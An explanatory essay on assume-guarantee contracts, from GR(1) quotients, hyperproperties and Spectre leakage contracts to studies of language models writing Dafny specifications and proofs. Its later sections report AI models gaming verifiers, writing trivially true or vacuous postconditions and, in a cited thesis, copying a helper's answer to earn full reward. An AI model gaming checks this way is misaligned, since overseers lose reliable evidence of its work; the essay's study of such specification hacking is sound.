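A contract for the missing part, combined with the existing part's contract, achieves the target exactly when it refines the quotient. Suppose the target is (true, R), a search that always reports correctly, and the existing part is the binary search with contract (S, R). The quotient's guarantee is (S ∧ R) ∨ (S ∧ ¬R), which simplifies to S, so the missing part must deliver a sorted array.

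A gap in the target carries over to the quotient, though. A part that discarded the user's data and delivered an empty array would meet this contract, since an empty array is sorted. The target required correct reports about the array the search receives, but didn't require that array to contain the user's data.

### Contracts that hide the wiring

A combined contract still mentions the signals that pass between the parts, which a buyer of the assembled system never sees. A usable contract must eliminate these internal signals. It replaces an assumption about an internal signal with a condition on the outside world that ensures the assumption holds whatever value the signal takes, and it replaces a guarantee about an internal signal with the consequences for the visible outputs.

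Earlier tools could check a refinement an engineer proposed, but Narter and colleagues know of none that could carry out this elimination for contracts about behavior over time. Their method covers contracts in generalized reactivity (1) form, or GR(1). Each assumption or guarantee in this form consists of conditions on the start of a run, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often.

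Their example is an emergency braking system. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and sends speed commands to the vehicle, which follows them to within half a meter per second. An urgent warning is active at distances up to 10 meters, and a milder one between 10 and 15 meters. With no warning active, the supervisor may command any speed from a tenth to a fifth of the distance, so at 16 meters it may command as little as 1.6 meters per second. But the vehicle's contract assumes that commands to keep moving are at least 2 meters per second. When the software combined the two contracts, it produced a condition stated in neither, that the obstacle must be at least 20 meters away whenever no warning is active.

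In the same example, the quotient gives the requirements a supervisor must meet, given the vehicle. One target is that the speed in the next second, in meters per second, must not exceed the distance in meters minus 1. Since the vehicle can exceed its command by 0.5, the supervisor's commands must not exceed the distance minus 1.5. Another target is that the speed must repeatedly be at least 1.5 while no warning is active, which requires commands of at least 2. The existing supervisor meets the computed contract. The full system also has a third component, which predicts the remaining distance. Computing the quotient and the combined contract of all three components took a median of 0.93 seconds.

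The method gives up some precision to stay within GR(1). Suppose we know only that a bus keeps returning to a stop. To be sure of meeting it again and again, a passenger must eventually stay at the stop for good. GR(1) can't express "from some point on, always", so the method would return the stricter condition that the passenger is always at the stop. Narter and colleagues found no unsound results in 16,000 random tests. But excluding trivial cases, the method found the exact answer for only 35% of the assumption-style problems and 79% of the guarantee-style ones. A computed contract can therefore require more of the environment than the system needs, or guarantee less than the system delivers.

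The GR(1) method's run time depends mostly on the number of internal variables. On one family of true-or-false problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds with two variables to 27 seconds with six, and passed ten minutes with eight. An exact method based on automata was faster with seven variables (7.8 seconds versus 137), but it took more than five minutes with six "again and again" conditions, while the GR(1) method handled eight such conditions in 0.36 seconds or less.

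In the braking example, the distance arrives as a plain number. In a real car, it may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) list what a contract for such a component should state, including the units and coordinate system, the delay, an estimate of uncertainty, how to report an unclear observation, and the conditions under which the output is reliable. They stress that such a contract only documents what the component should do and is not in itself a formal guarantee.

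### Compatibility as a question about environments

Interface automata, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001, combine the assumption and the guarantee in a single state diagram. For each state, the diagram gives the inputs the component accepts and the outputs it may send. Leaving an input out of a state expresses the assumption that the environment won't send it then. Two components reach an error state if one sends an output that the other doesn't accept in its current state.

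In their example, a sender tries twice to transmit a message over a channel and reports a failure if both attempts fail. The component that uses the sender cannot accept this report, so the pair can go wrong. De Alfaro and Henzinger still call the two compatible because they work together in some environment, one where the channel never fails twice in a row. That requirement becomes the pair's assumption about the channel, much as the 20-meter condition became an assumption about the road. Two components are incompatible only if no environment can keep them out of an error state.

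This approach can resolve the client-server case because a state diagram advances one step at a time. If the server's diagram does not accept a fifth outstanding request and the client's does not accept a duplicate reply, a search through their joint states from the start never reaches an error. The search replaces the inductive proof, but it has to explore the joint states of the two interfaces. The diagrams also describe only which steps may come next, so they can't require that something eventually happens.

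### What a refined part can lose

A refinement of a component allows only some of the component's runs, so any statement true of every run of the component is also true of every run of the refinement. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such statements *trace properties*. An example is "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". Safety and liveness properties are both trace properties, so refinement preserves them.

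Refining a system can make it lose secrecy. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system holds a secret bit h and nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the value of h, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs h is a refinement of it, because every one of its runs was already possible, but it reveals the secret every time.

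Inspecting runs one by one would not expose the leak. A run with secret 1 and output 1 is harmless in the original system because a run with secret 1 and output 0 is also possible. The refinement leaks because it removes that second run.

Clarkson and Schneider therefore treat such a policy as a property of the whole set of runs, which they call a *hyperproperty*. Formally, a trace property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, one for each system that the policy allows. The requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under one second is also a hyperproperty, although it doesn't concern secrecy. A refinement that keeps only the slow runs violates it.

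A hyperproperty survives refinement if removing runs from an acceptable system always leaves an acceptable system. One such policy on secrets, *observational determinism*, requires that any two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates this. But the policy also rejects the original system in the example, because its public output varies from run to run. Clarkson and Schneider give reasons to want such variation, for instance when a scheduler without access to secrets orders events. A designer who wants secrecy to survive every refinement may have to give up this variation.

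Checking these policies also takes more work. Two runs are enough to refute observational determinism, so a verifier can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the pair. The usual contract languages can't express such comparisons. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) explains that standard temporal logics refer to one run at a time, and introduces logics that refer to several. GR(1) is a fragment of one of the standard logics, so no GR(1) contract can express a policy that depends on comparing runs.

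### Secure parts that leak together

Composition can destroy secrecy even if nobody replaces a part. McLean (1994) points out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that Abadi and Lamport's composition principle does not protect against this, because it covers only trace properties.

McLean analyzes an example due to Daryl McCullough, whose *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) had studied the joining of secure systems. Two units process secret jobs, and each passes a job on when it finishes. When a cancel command arrives, a busy unit publishes nothing, while an idle unit publishes the message "nothing to cancel" half the time, at random. A spy program that can submit secret jobs might try to signal to a public observer by keeping a unit busy. But if each unit works so fast that it is always idle when the command arrives, the message appears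 half the time whatever the spy does, and neither unit leaks anything.

When the units are connected in a loop, each passes its finished jobs to the other without delay. A single job circulates forever, so one of the units is always busy with it. Both units publish the message in a quarter of the cases if the spy submits no job, but never if the spy submits one. An observer who sees both messages therefore knows that the spy has submitted nothing. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although each unit alone has a capacity of zero.

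McLean identifies the feedback as the cause. Many secrecy policies require that for any two runs, a third run exists that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Feedback makes this requirement harder to meet, because each unit's output must also fit the other's input at every step. Composition without feedback is less likely to break such a policy. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback loops preserves noninterference, the policy that secret activity must not affect what public users see. They also gave a method for composing systems with feedback loops.

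Another solution is to choose a stricter policy that still holds however systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. McLean proposes a simpler one, separability, under which any secret side of a run can occur with any public side. But separability rules out systems in which public events affect secret ones, such as one that records public activity in a secret audit file.

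### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre, an attack that exposed secrets on ordinary processors through a feature that had made them faster. A processor's instruction set serves as a contract between hardware and software. It specifies how each instruction changes the registers and memory, but by design it omits how long the instruction takes. Timing can depend heavily on the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. According to *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026), a read from the cache takes a few clock cycles, while a read from main memory may take hundreds.

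To avoid waiting, a modern processor predicts which way a branch in the program will go and continues on that basis. If the prediction turns out wrong, it restores the registers and memory to their earlier state. It does not fully restore the cache. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, give the basic version of the attack. A program checks that an index y lies within an array A, reads the value A[y], and uses that value to choose a position in another array, B. The attack then has four steps:

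1. The attacker supplies a y beyond the end of A, where a secret is stored.
2. The processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, and reads the secret.
3. It uses the secret to choose a position in B, which brings that part of B into the cache.
4. The processor discovers the mistake and undoes everything except the change to the cache. By timing later reads, the attacker finds out which part of B is now fast to read, and so learns the secret.

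The program never reads outside the array in any run that the instruction set describes, and a proof of this would be correct. The processor also satisfies its contract, since the registers and memory end up with the right values. But the instruction set permits any timing, just as the specification in Clarkson and Schneider's example permitted any output, and speculation produces timings that depend on secrets.

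Spectre undermined the rules that cryptographic programmers followed. According to Reineke, they had assumed that code was safe if it didn't branch on secrets, use them to choose memory addresses, or pass them to instructions whose duration depends on their inputs. This was an assumption about the hardware, and modern processors did not meet it. Reineke warns that future optimizations could break the security of existing programs in the same way, without violating anything that the instruction set guarantees.

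### Contracts that mention leaks

Guarnieri and colleagues proposed adding the missing information to the contract. A hardware-software contract specifies what an attacker might learn when each instruction executes. A processor satisfies the contract if an attacker can never distinguish two runs for which the contract lists the same observations. The attacker may learn less than the contract allows.

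Reineke describes a small processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lists the divisor as a possible leak is correct for this processor, and so is a more precise contract that lists only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lists the number being divided but not the divisor is wrong. Under either correct contract, a program can safely divide a secret by 7.

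The proof that a program is secure then splits into a software proof and a hardware proof. Both consider two runs of the program that differ only in their secrets. The software proof shows that the contract lists the same observations for both runs. The hardware proof shows that if those observations match, an attacker can't tell the runs apart. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) expresses this as a conditional requirement that the hardware leak no secrets if the program satisfies a constraint. This is the non-circular rule again, except that each premise compares two runs.

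The contracts differ in how they divide the work. Guarnieri and colleagues define several, of which three matter most for Spectre:

| What may leak | Processors that satisfy the contract | What software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Branch outcomes and memory addresses in normal execution | Simple ones without speculation | Keep secrets out of branches and addresses |
| The same, and also on wrongly predicted paths | Speculating ones, with or without the proposed defenses | Keep secrets out of branches and addresses on those paths too |
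| Branch outcomes, addresses and loaded values in normal execution | Speculating ones with the proposed defenses | Never load a secret in normal execution |

Under the contract that exposes loaded values, a web browser can run an untrusted program safely with ordinary bounds checks, because the program has no legitimate need to load secrets. Cryptographic code can't use that contract because it has to compute with secrets. Some of the defenses delay only operations that depend on speculatively loaded data, so they don't protect a secret that the program loaded during normal execution before the branch.

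So cryptographic code needs extra checks or speculation barriers, which are instructions that stop the processor from running ahead. Guarnieri and colleagues tested four small programs against the contract that covers wrongly predicted paths. All four failed as written but passed with a barrier after every branch. Each barrier removes some of the speed gained from speculation. Hardware defenses that protect more programs also generally slow the processor down more.

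Proving that a real processor satisfies such a contract is harder still. Reineke reports that researchers have proved this only for relatively simple processors, because the proof methods don't scale to complex commercial ones, whose designs are usually secret. For commercial chips, researchers run many pairs of test programs and look for violations. This testing has found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, but it can't show that none remain. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. These modes don't exclude timing differences caused by speculation, and how to express the modes as precise contracts remains an open question.

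Each of these contracts also covers only one kind of attacker, such as one who can see in every cycle whether an instruction has finished. A processor that is secure against that attacker may still leak secrets through its power consumption. Researchers have written separate contracts for power and proved that Ibex, a small open-source processor, satisfies one.

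## Does passing a verifier give an artifact a usable contract?

Engineers could write leakage contracts for processors because they had learned from Spectre what the old contract failed to cover. Someone who receives a routine found by a search usually knows much less about it. They have the code and know that some verifier accepted it. The verifier's acceptance is a contract of some kind, but whether other components can use it depends on what the verifier checked.

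### What each kind of verifier establishes

Suppose four searches each produce a lookup routine, and each search uses a different verifier. The winning routines come with these contracts:

| Verifier | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tests | The input is one of the 500 | The output is the expected one |
| Simulator | The surroundings behave like the model | The score from the simulated runs |
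| Benchmark | The workload and machine match the measured ones | The measured speed |
| Proof checker | The stated precondition | The stated postcondition |

A caller can rarely discharge the first assumption, because it would have to send only inputs from the list. Engineers normally expect a routine that passes 500 tests to work on similar inputs too, and they are often right, but no one can prove that the calling code will send only "similar" inputs.

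The guarantees in the next two rows cause a different problem. A simulator or benchmark often reports an average over a set of runs, which doesn't guarantee the result of any single run. For example, if a neighboring component needs every answer within a second, a mean response time of half a second doesn't ensure that.

A proof has neither weakness, because it covers every run that the precondition allows. But it establishes only the stated postcondition, as a study of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, illustrates. In Dafny, the programmer writes a method's assumption after the keyword `requires` and its guarantee after `ensures`. For example, a method that adds the numbers from 0 to n may require that n is at least 0 and ensure that the result is n(n + 1)/2. The verifier often needs hints as well, such as a loop invariant, which is a condition that stays true on every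 pass through a loop. Here the invariant is that the sum after i passes is i(i + 1)/2.

In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system 250 competitive programming problems with the contracts already written. The system had to write the code and the hints, and it could revise them up to 20 times using Dafny's error messages. It solved 56.4% of the problems, including 127 of the 200 easy and medium ones. Breen and colleagues translated the 127 solutions into Python and ran the original competition tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer.

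The proofs established what the contracts specified, but the contracts set no limit on time or memory, so the system could choose slow methods that were easier to prove correct. Part of the slowness came from the translation, because Dafny's sets and maps run slowly in Python. A neighboring component with a deadline couldn't have relied on these routines, even though every one had a valid proof.

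### What a neighboring component needs

Consider a program that sorts an array, calls a routine that records the largest element in a log, and then runs a binary search on the array. The search assumes that the array is sorted. To discharge that assumption, a proof needs three things from the contracts of the other parts:

- **An explicit assumption.** The sorter may itself need something, such as elements that it can compare. The calling code can't establish a condition that nobody has written down.
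- **A strong enough guarantee.** "The output is in ascending order" discharges the search's assumption. "The output has the same length as the input" is also true of the sorter, but doesn't help.
- **A limit on side effects.** The logging routine runs between the sort and the search. If it may rearrange the array, the sorter's guarantee no longer holds when the search begins.

Owicki and Gries dealt with the last problem by checking every assertion against every assignment in the other processes. Dafny instead puts the limit in the contract, where a method's `modifies` clause lists the only existing objects it may change, so a caller knows that everything else stays the same. Ordinary tests rarely provide this information. A test that only checks whether the logged value is correct would pass even if the routine had reversed the array.

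When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's contract and ignores its code. This makes Dafny well suited to testing whether machine-written components come with contracts that others can use.

### Contracts that rule nothing out

In the algebra of contracts, a contract with assumption A and guarantee G allows every run that satisfies G ∨ ¬A. It therefore allows every run if G is always true or A can never be true. A routine with the guarantee "11 is greater than 10" can return anything, and so can a routine that assumes 0 = 1. A proof checker correctly accepts both routines, since every component meets these contracts.

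These are extreme cases of a *vacuous contract*, one that doesn't constrain the behavior that matters. Many look more reasonable. For example, if a method should return the largest number in a list, the guarantee "the result is at least 0" rules out negative results, but a method that always returns 0 satisfies it.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often machine-written programs that pass Dafny's verifier come with a meaningful contract. They reproduced Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it to Python. They ran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of programming exercises, generating ten programs per exercise. The smallest collection, HumanEval, has 164 short exercises.

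| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some properties of these programs, such as termination, but none from which a caller could derive anything about the result.

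Even so, 92.6% of the 1,640 programs for HumanEval passed the standard tests, and 77.4% passed a larger test suite. The accepted programs without a postcondition passed the standard tests more often than those with one (94.2% against 80.2%). Vempaty and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that writing postconditions makes code worse, because the exercises in the two groups may differ in difficulty. But it does show that a missing contract is a separate problem from faulty code. Someone using one of these programs has good evidence from the tests that it works, but almost none from the proof.

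One caveat to the 1.9% figure is that the pipeline never asked for postconditions. Its prompt includes an example method with some expected outputs but no postcondition, and the model copied that pattern. Dafny assumes during verification that the real outputs match the expected ones, and checks this only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not the pipeline.

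Second, their check is syntactic. It tests whether the postcondition names a condition or function defined in a separate specification file. A useful postcondition written out in full, such as "the result is twice the input", therefore fails, while a named condition that is always true passes. The 94.7% with no postcondition is firmer evidence than the 1.9%, because it doesn't depend on how anyone phrases a specification.

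### Contracts that are too weak

Vempaty and colleagues also have their own pipeline, in which separate AI agents write the specification, the code and the proof. When they audited an early version, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the syntactic check. One had the postcondition "the result is at least 0", and its code returned 0. The pipeline now rejects such components, and all 18,008 verified components in the study passed the check.

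On a set of 208 basic Rust programming exercises, the pipeline produced 1,080 programs in which it had verified every component, but 124 of them (11.48%) still failed hidden tests. On a harder set of 687 problems, 229 of 1,545 such programs (14.82%) failed.

In an example that Vempaty and colleagues constructed, the postcondition of a method for finding the maximum of a list refers to a specification called MaxCorrect, as the check requires. But MaxCorrect requires only that the result is not negative, so the proof succeeds even though the method returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

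Some of the 353 failures may have other causes. A program can also fail a hidden test because of an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a fault in the tests, or a time limit, and Vempaty and colleagues don't say how many failures had each cause. Time limits are a plausible cause because every failure in *AxDafny* was due to time or memory.

Vempaty and colleagues also checked the contracts more directly. For the 1,316 verified programs in the harder set that passed the hidden tests, they compared each precondition with a reference and ran each postcondition on outputs known to be right or wrong. Only 535 programs (41%) passed these stricter checks, so most of the correct programs in this sample had inadequate contracts. A user who only runs such a program may never notice the problem, but it will surface when a neighboring component's proof has to rely on the contract.

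In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes to add contracts and proof hints to existing Dafny code. To measure the strength of each contract, they checked whether it refined a reference contract, and so could replace it for every caller. The reference contracts came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some may have been weak themselves.

When Yan and colleagues rewarded models only for valid syntax and acceptance by the verifier, the models learned to write contracts that were easy to prove. Dafny accepted 92.6% of the answers from the largest model (14 billion parameters), but only 37.3% were at least as strong as the reference. The smallest model (half a billion parameters) had a similar acceptance rate, 92.8%, but only 20.7% of its answers met that standard. Adding a reward for strength lowered the largest model's acceptance rate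 to 85.9% but raised its share of strong contracts to 55.3%.

Some of the weak postconditions were trivially true, such as "11 > 10" or the claim that a list's length is at least 0. Others were close to useful. One method searches a square grid for a cell marked "p". The reference contract assumes that such a cell exists and guarantees that the method returns its position. A model trained on acceptance alone guaranteed only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the width of the grid. A neighboring component that reads the cell at that position can't be verified from this guarantee, because it allows a coordinate of −1, which is outside the grid.

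A reference makes it possible to detect such contracts, but new code usually has none. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluating specification quality as the bottleneck for verified code generation.

### Contracts that have to fit together

Each of these studies judges a contract by itself or against a reference. A contract in a larger system also has to fit the contracts next to it. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called DafnyCOMP. The researchers chained together two to five functions from a collection of programming exercises, so that each function's output is the next one's input. A language model translated the chains into Dafny, with contracts, and the researchers kept 300 programs that the verifier had accepted.

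They then deleted every function's contract, including preconditions, postconditions and clauses that limit side effects. The model under test is given the remaining code and has to write contracts that let the whole program pass verification.

One of the functions, digitSum, adds up the digits of a whole number n. According to the *Local Success Does Not Compose* project page, its code starts with a total of 0 and repeatedly adds the last digit and removes it, for as long as the remaining number is above 0. Suppose the next function in the chain assumes that its input is at least 0. Here are four contracts that a model might write for digitSum:

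| Contract for digitSum | Does the code meet it? | Does it discharge the next function's assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | Yes | No |
| Guarantees a result of at least 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantees a result of at least 1 | No, because the digits of 0 add up to 0 | It would if it were true |
| Assumes that n is at least 1 and guarantees a result of at least 1 | Yes | Yes, but now the caller must supply a positive number |

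The first contract is the easiest to prove, but its inadequacy shows up only at the call to the next function, not in digitSum itself. The last contract solves that problem but requires a stronger guarantee from another function earlier in the chain.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and report that 95.67% of the answers were valid Dafny but only 3.69% passed verification, compared with about 58% on an earlier benchmark of single functions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7% of the tasks in eight attempts. The 3.69% figure is hard to reconcile with their results table, in which the 13 models average about 1.3% even with eight attempts each.

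They sorted 900 failures by cause:

- In 39.2%, a contract was too weak, too strong or inconsistent with its neighbors. A missing "the result is at least 0" on digitSum is their main example.
- In 21.7%, the annotations contradicted the code. One answer asserted that 0 is at least 1.
- In 14.1%, an inductive argument broke down, for example because a loop invariant was true at the start but not after each pass.
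- The remaining 25% included syntax errors and timeouts.

The largest group of failures concerns the fit between contracts, although it accounts for well under half of the total. The comparison with single functions also overstates the effect of composition, because Xu and colleagues deliberately chose complicated functions. A typical DafnyCOMP program needs seven loop invariants, while programs in DafnyBench, another single-function benchmark, need about two annotations. Isolating the effect of composition would require testing the same functions both separately and in chains.

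The version of DafnyCOMP that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) published at the machine learning conference ICLR adds 100 programs in which the calls branch and rejoin instead of forming a single chain. Scores on the chains were even lower than in the earlier version. The best model solved 2% in eight attempts, and most solved less than 1%. The branching programs were no easier. Neither version includes functions that depend on each other in a circle, so the benchmark tests only the simpler kind of composition, which doesn't need the inductive rules that circular dependence requires.

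In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to the architecture of language models, which they think can't support compositional reasoning. *Re:Form* had already provided evidence against this. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model with an ordinary architecture, rewarding strong contracts, and the verifier then accepted 14.0% of the model's first attempts at 300 DafnyCOMP programs. That is twice what the best model in the preprint achieved in eight attempts. About half of the accepted contracts, 7.7% of all answers, were at least as strong as the reference. A small amount of suitable training therefore greatly improved a low success rate.

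The models in the 2025 preprint are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025, and models have since improved quickly at related tasks. One such task is DafnyBench, which removes loop invariants and assertions but leaves the contracts in place. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single newer model. Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% by letting a model revise its answers. The DafnyCOMP scores are therefore better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what current models can do.

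### When a person supplies the contracts

Models already do well at proving contracts that people have written, even in large systems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. Each task is to prove one function or one lemma, an intermediate statement that other proofs use. Each task's file contains the contracts of everything the function depends on, and the verifier assumes that those contracts hold.

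This is assume-guarantee reasoning with one part automated. People have divided the system and written contracts that fit together, averaging 498 lines of specification per task. The model has to prove a single guarantee from assumptions that other proofs establish.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, proved 797 of the 849, or 94%. The weakest model in the study, o4-mini, proved 17% with the same kind of general coding agent. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of tasks from an operating system whose code was not yet public, so it can't simply have memorized the proofs. Models also completed 33 proofs that an operating system's developers had not finished.

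Yang and colleagues then made 460 of the tasks harder. The original developers had used helper lemmas in these tasks, and the standard version gives the model the statements of those lemmas without their proofs. Without the statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost per task rose to $52. On the hardest project, which manages software on clusters of computers, it proved only 41% of the tasks, at an average of $96 per task.

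Proofs in that project often require an inductive invariant, a statement that is stronger than the desired one but easier to prove because each step preserves it. Finding the helper assertions for Namjoshi and Trefler's circular rule requires similar invention. The 87% result shows that a 2025 model could often do this within a single proof, where the final statement was fixed and the model could use the verifier to check each attempt.

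### When the model writes the contract

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, tested whether models could write the contracts themselves. They removed all contracts and proof hints from 110 Dafny programs, leaving the code, a description in plain English and a few test cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel and revising their answers after each error, produced annotations that passed verification for 108 of the programs (98.2%), in two attempts on average.

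Faria and colleagues also compared the contracts' preconditions and postconditions with those written by experts, and found them logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs.

The test cases explain much of the difference from the earlier results. Each test is a small piece of calling code, and instead of running it, Dafny has to prove its expected result from the contract alone. For example, a test calls a linear search for the value 2 in the array 3, 2, 1, 3 and asserts that the result is index 1. If the postcondition is too weak to imply this, verification fails even when the code is correct.

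One attempt at this contract guaranteed that a result of −1 means the value is absent, and that a result of 0 or more is a position where the value occurs. It also allowed a result of −2, about which it promised nothing. The search itself passed verification, but every test failed. Once the model added that the result is at least −1, the tests passed too. Each test thus represents a neighboring component with fixed requirements, and its failure shows the model that the postcondition is too weak to meet them, as an empty postcondition would be.

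Tests of this kind don't catch a contract that guarantees too much. Another version of the linear search guaranteed the position of the value's first occurrence, which was true of the code, but the description required only some position where the value occurs. Such a guarantee discharges every assumption that the intended one would, but it makes the component harder to replace, because a faster search that returns a different occurrence would violate the contract even though it satisfies the description. To detect contracts that are too strong, Faria and colleagues checked whether Dafny could prove statements that should not be provable, such as "the result is 0" for a value that occurs at both 0 and 3.

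The programs were small, with an average of 23 lines of code, and the task was usually to write the contract of one main method. So 98.2% and the DafnyCOMP scores measure different abilities, and both can be accurate. The studies differ in what is already fixed when the model starts:

| | Contract of the component | Needs of its neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Given | Given, in their contracts |
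| Faria and colleagues | Model writes it | Given, in the tests |
| DafnyCOMP | Model writes it | Model writes them too |

In the first two rows, a failed verification narrows down what to change. If the contract is given, the code, the proof or the hints must change. If the tests are given and a test fails, the guarantee is probably too weak or the proof needs another hint. In the last row, Dafny may fail to prove the precondition of a call, and the model has to choose between strengthening the first function's guarantee and weakening the second function's assumption. Either change can break another proof, because the first function's code may not satisfy the stronger guarantee, and the second function may not meet its own guarantee under the weaker assumption.

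A set of contracts can also fit together and still be useless. If the last function in a chain guarantees nothing about its result, the functions can discharge all of each other's assumptions while the program as a whole guarantees nothing. A verifier can check that the contracts fit together, but only someone who knows what the system is for can judge the contract of the whole. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, writing that they have no evidence that models are good at turning a whole project's goal into the right specification for every function. People had done this before the benchmark began.

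## What does search do with behavior the contract leaves open?

Every contract leaves some behavior open, usually on purpose. A contract for sorting may not specify which of two equal elements comes first, so the implementer can choose whichever order is fastest. An engineer who knows what the part is for usually settles such details sensibly, but a search selects only by the verifier's score. If unwanted behavior raises the score, a longer search is more likely to select an implementation with that behavior.

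### How selection finds rare loopholes

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the candidates that a verifier accepts uses a loophole, meaning behavior that the verifier allows but its designers would have rejected. Suppose also that these candidates score higher than all the others, so the search selects one whenever it generates one. The chance that none of n independent accepted candidates uses a loophole is 0.999ⁿ. For 100 candidates this is 90.5%, so the winner uses a loophole about 10% of the time. For 10,000 candidates it is about 0.005%, so the winner almost certainly uses one.

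Making the verifier stricter has a limited effect when the search is large. If it rejects nine-tenths of the candidates that use a loophole, the best of 10,000 candidates still uses one 63% of the time, and the best of 100,000 almost always does.

The result depends heavily on how much the loophole raises the score. This table gives the chance that the winner uses it in three cases, with 1 in 1,000 candidates using it each time:

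| Candidates | Loophole always scores highest | Loophole adds one standard deviation | Loophole doesn't affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3% | 0.1% |

If scores follow a bell curve, as in the middle case, a typical loophole candidate beats about 84% of the others but rarely beats the best of them. In the last case, the winner is no more likely to use the loophole than any other candidate, however long the search runs.

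The calculation also assumes that candidates are independent, but they often aren't. In AlphaEvolve, for example, a program with a loophole can pass it on to its descendants, which makes loopholes more common than the calculation predicts. But if most candidates are near copies of each other, 10,000 of them may have no more variety than a few hundred independent ones, and selection can't find a loophole that none of the candidates use.

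The consequences for other components depend on whether the guarantee or the assumption is incomplete. If the guarantee is too weak, the artifact can do less than its users intended. If the assumption is too weak, the artifact can need more from its environment than the contract states, so it may fail even when a neighboring component supplies everything the contract requires.

### When the guarantee is too weak

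In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs for contracts supplied with the tasks. He used reinforcement learning, a form of search that adjusts the model itself. For each task the model wrote eight programs, Dafny checked them, and training made programs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, then fell to 53.9% by the end of the run. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so these figures are not quite success rates.

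Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks and found two ways it had earned full reward without solving the problem. The contract for a task about packing cowbells into boxes guaranteed only a result of at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. Another task was to compute the area of a farm left after some of it is taken up. Its contract required the result to equal the output of a helper function already in the task file, and the model's program just called that function.

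Tan counts both as specification hacking, which makes sense if the aim is to teach a model to program. But other components can rely only on the farm program, because it returns the right area and its contract specifies exactly that, while the cowbell program's contract is vacuous. The farm program was a problem only for training, because the model was rewarded for copying an answer it should have worked out.

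Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from such programs. On those five, the model's answers became short and began to repeat the same templates, which suggests that it was learning easy ways to earn reward as well as how to write Dafny.

To remove the loopholes, Tan had another language model grade 2,334 tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the original problem, and how much of the answer the contract gave away. After filtering, 1,149 remained. In a new run on these tasks, the average reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The difference from 53.9% doesn't measure the effect of the loopholes alone, since the new tasks came from a wider range of sources and required a different answer format.

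Filtering also made learning harder. This kind of training compares the model's eight answers to each task, so the model learns nothing from a task when all eight fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success. In a third run, a 30-billion-parameter model could try each task up to four times and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. It verified 31.1% of the filtered tasks, up from 5.4% before training. The larger model may account for much of this, because 87 of the 90 successes in the logged validation runs came on the first attempt, before the model had received any error messages.

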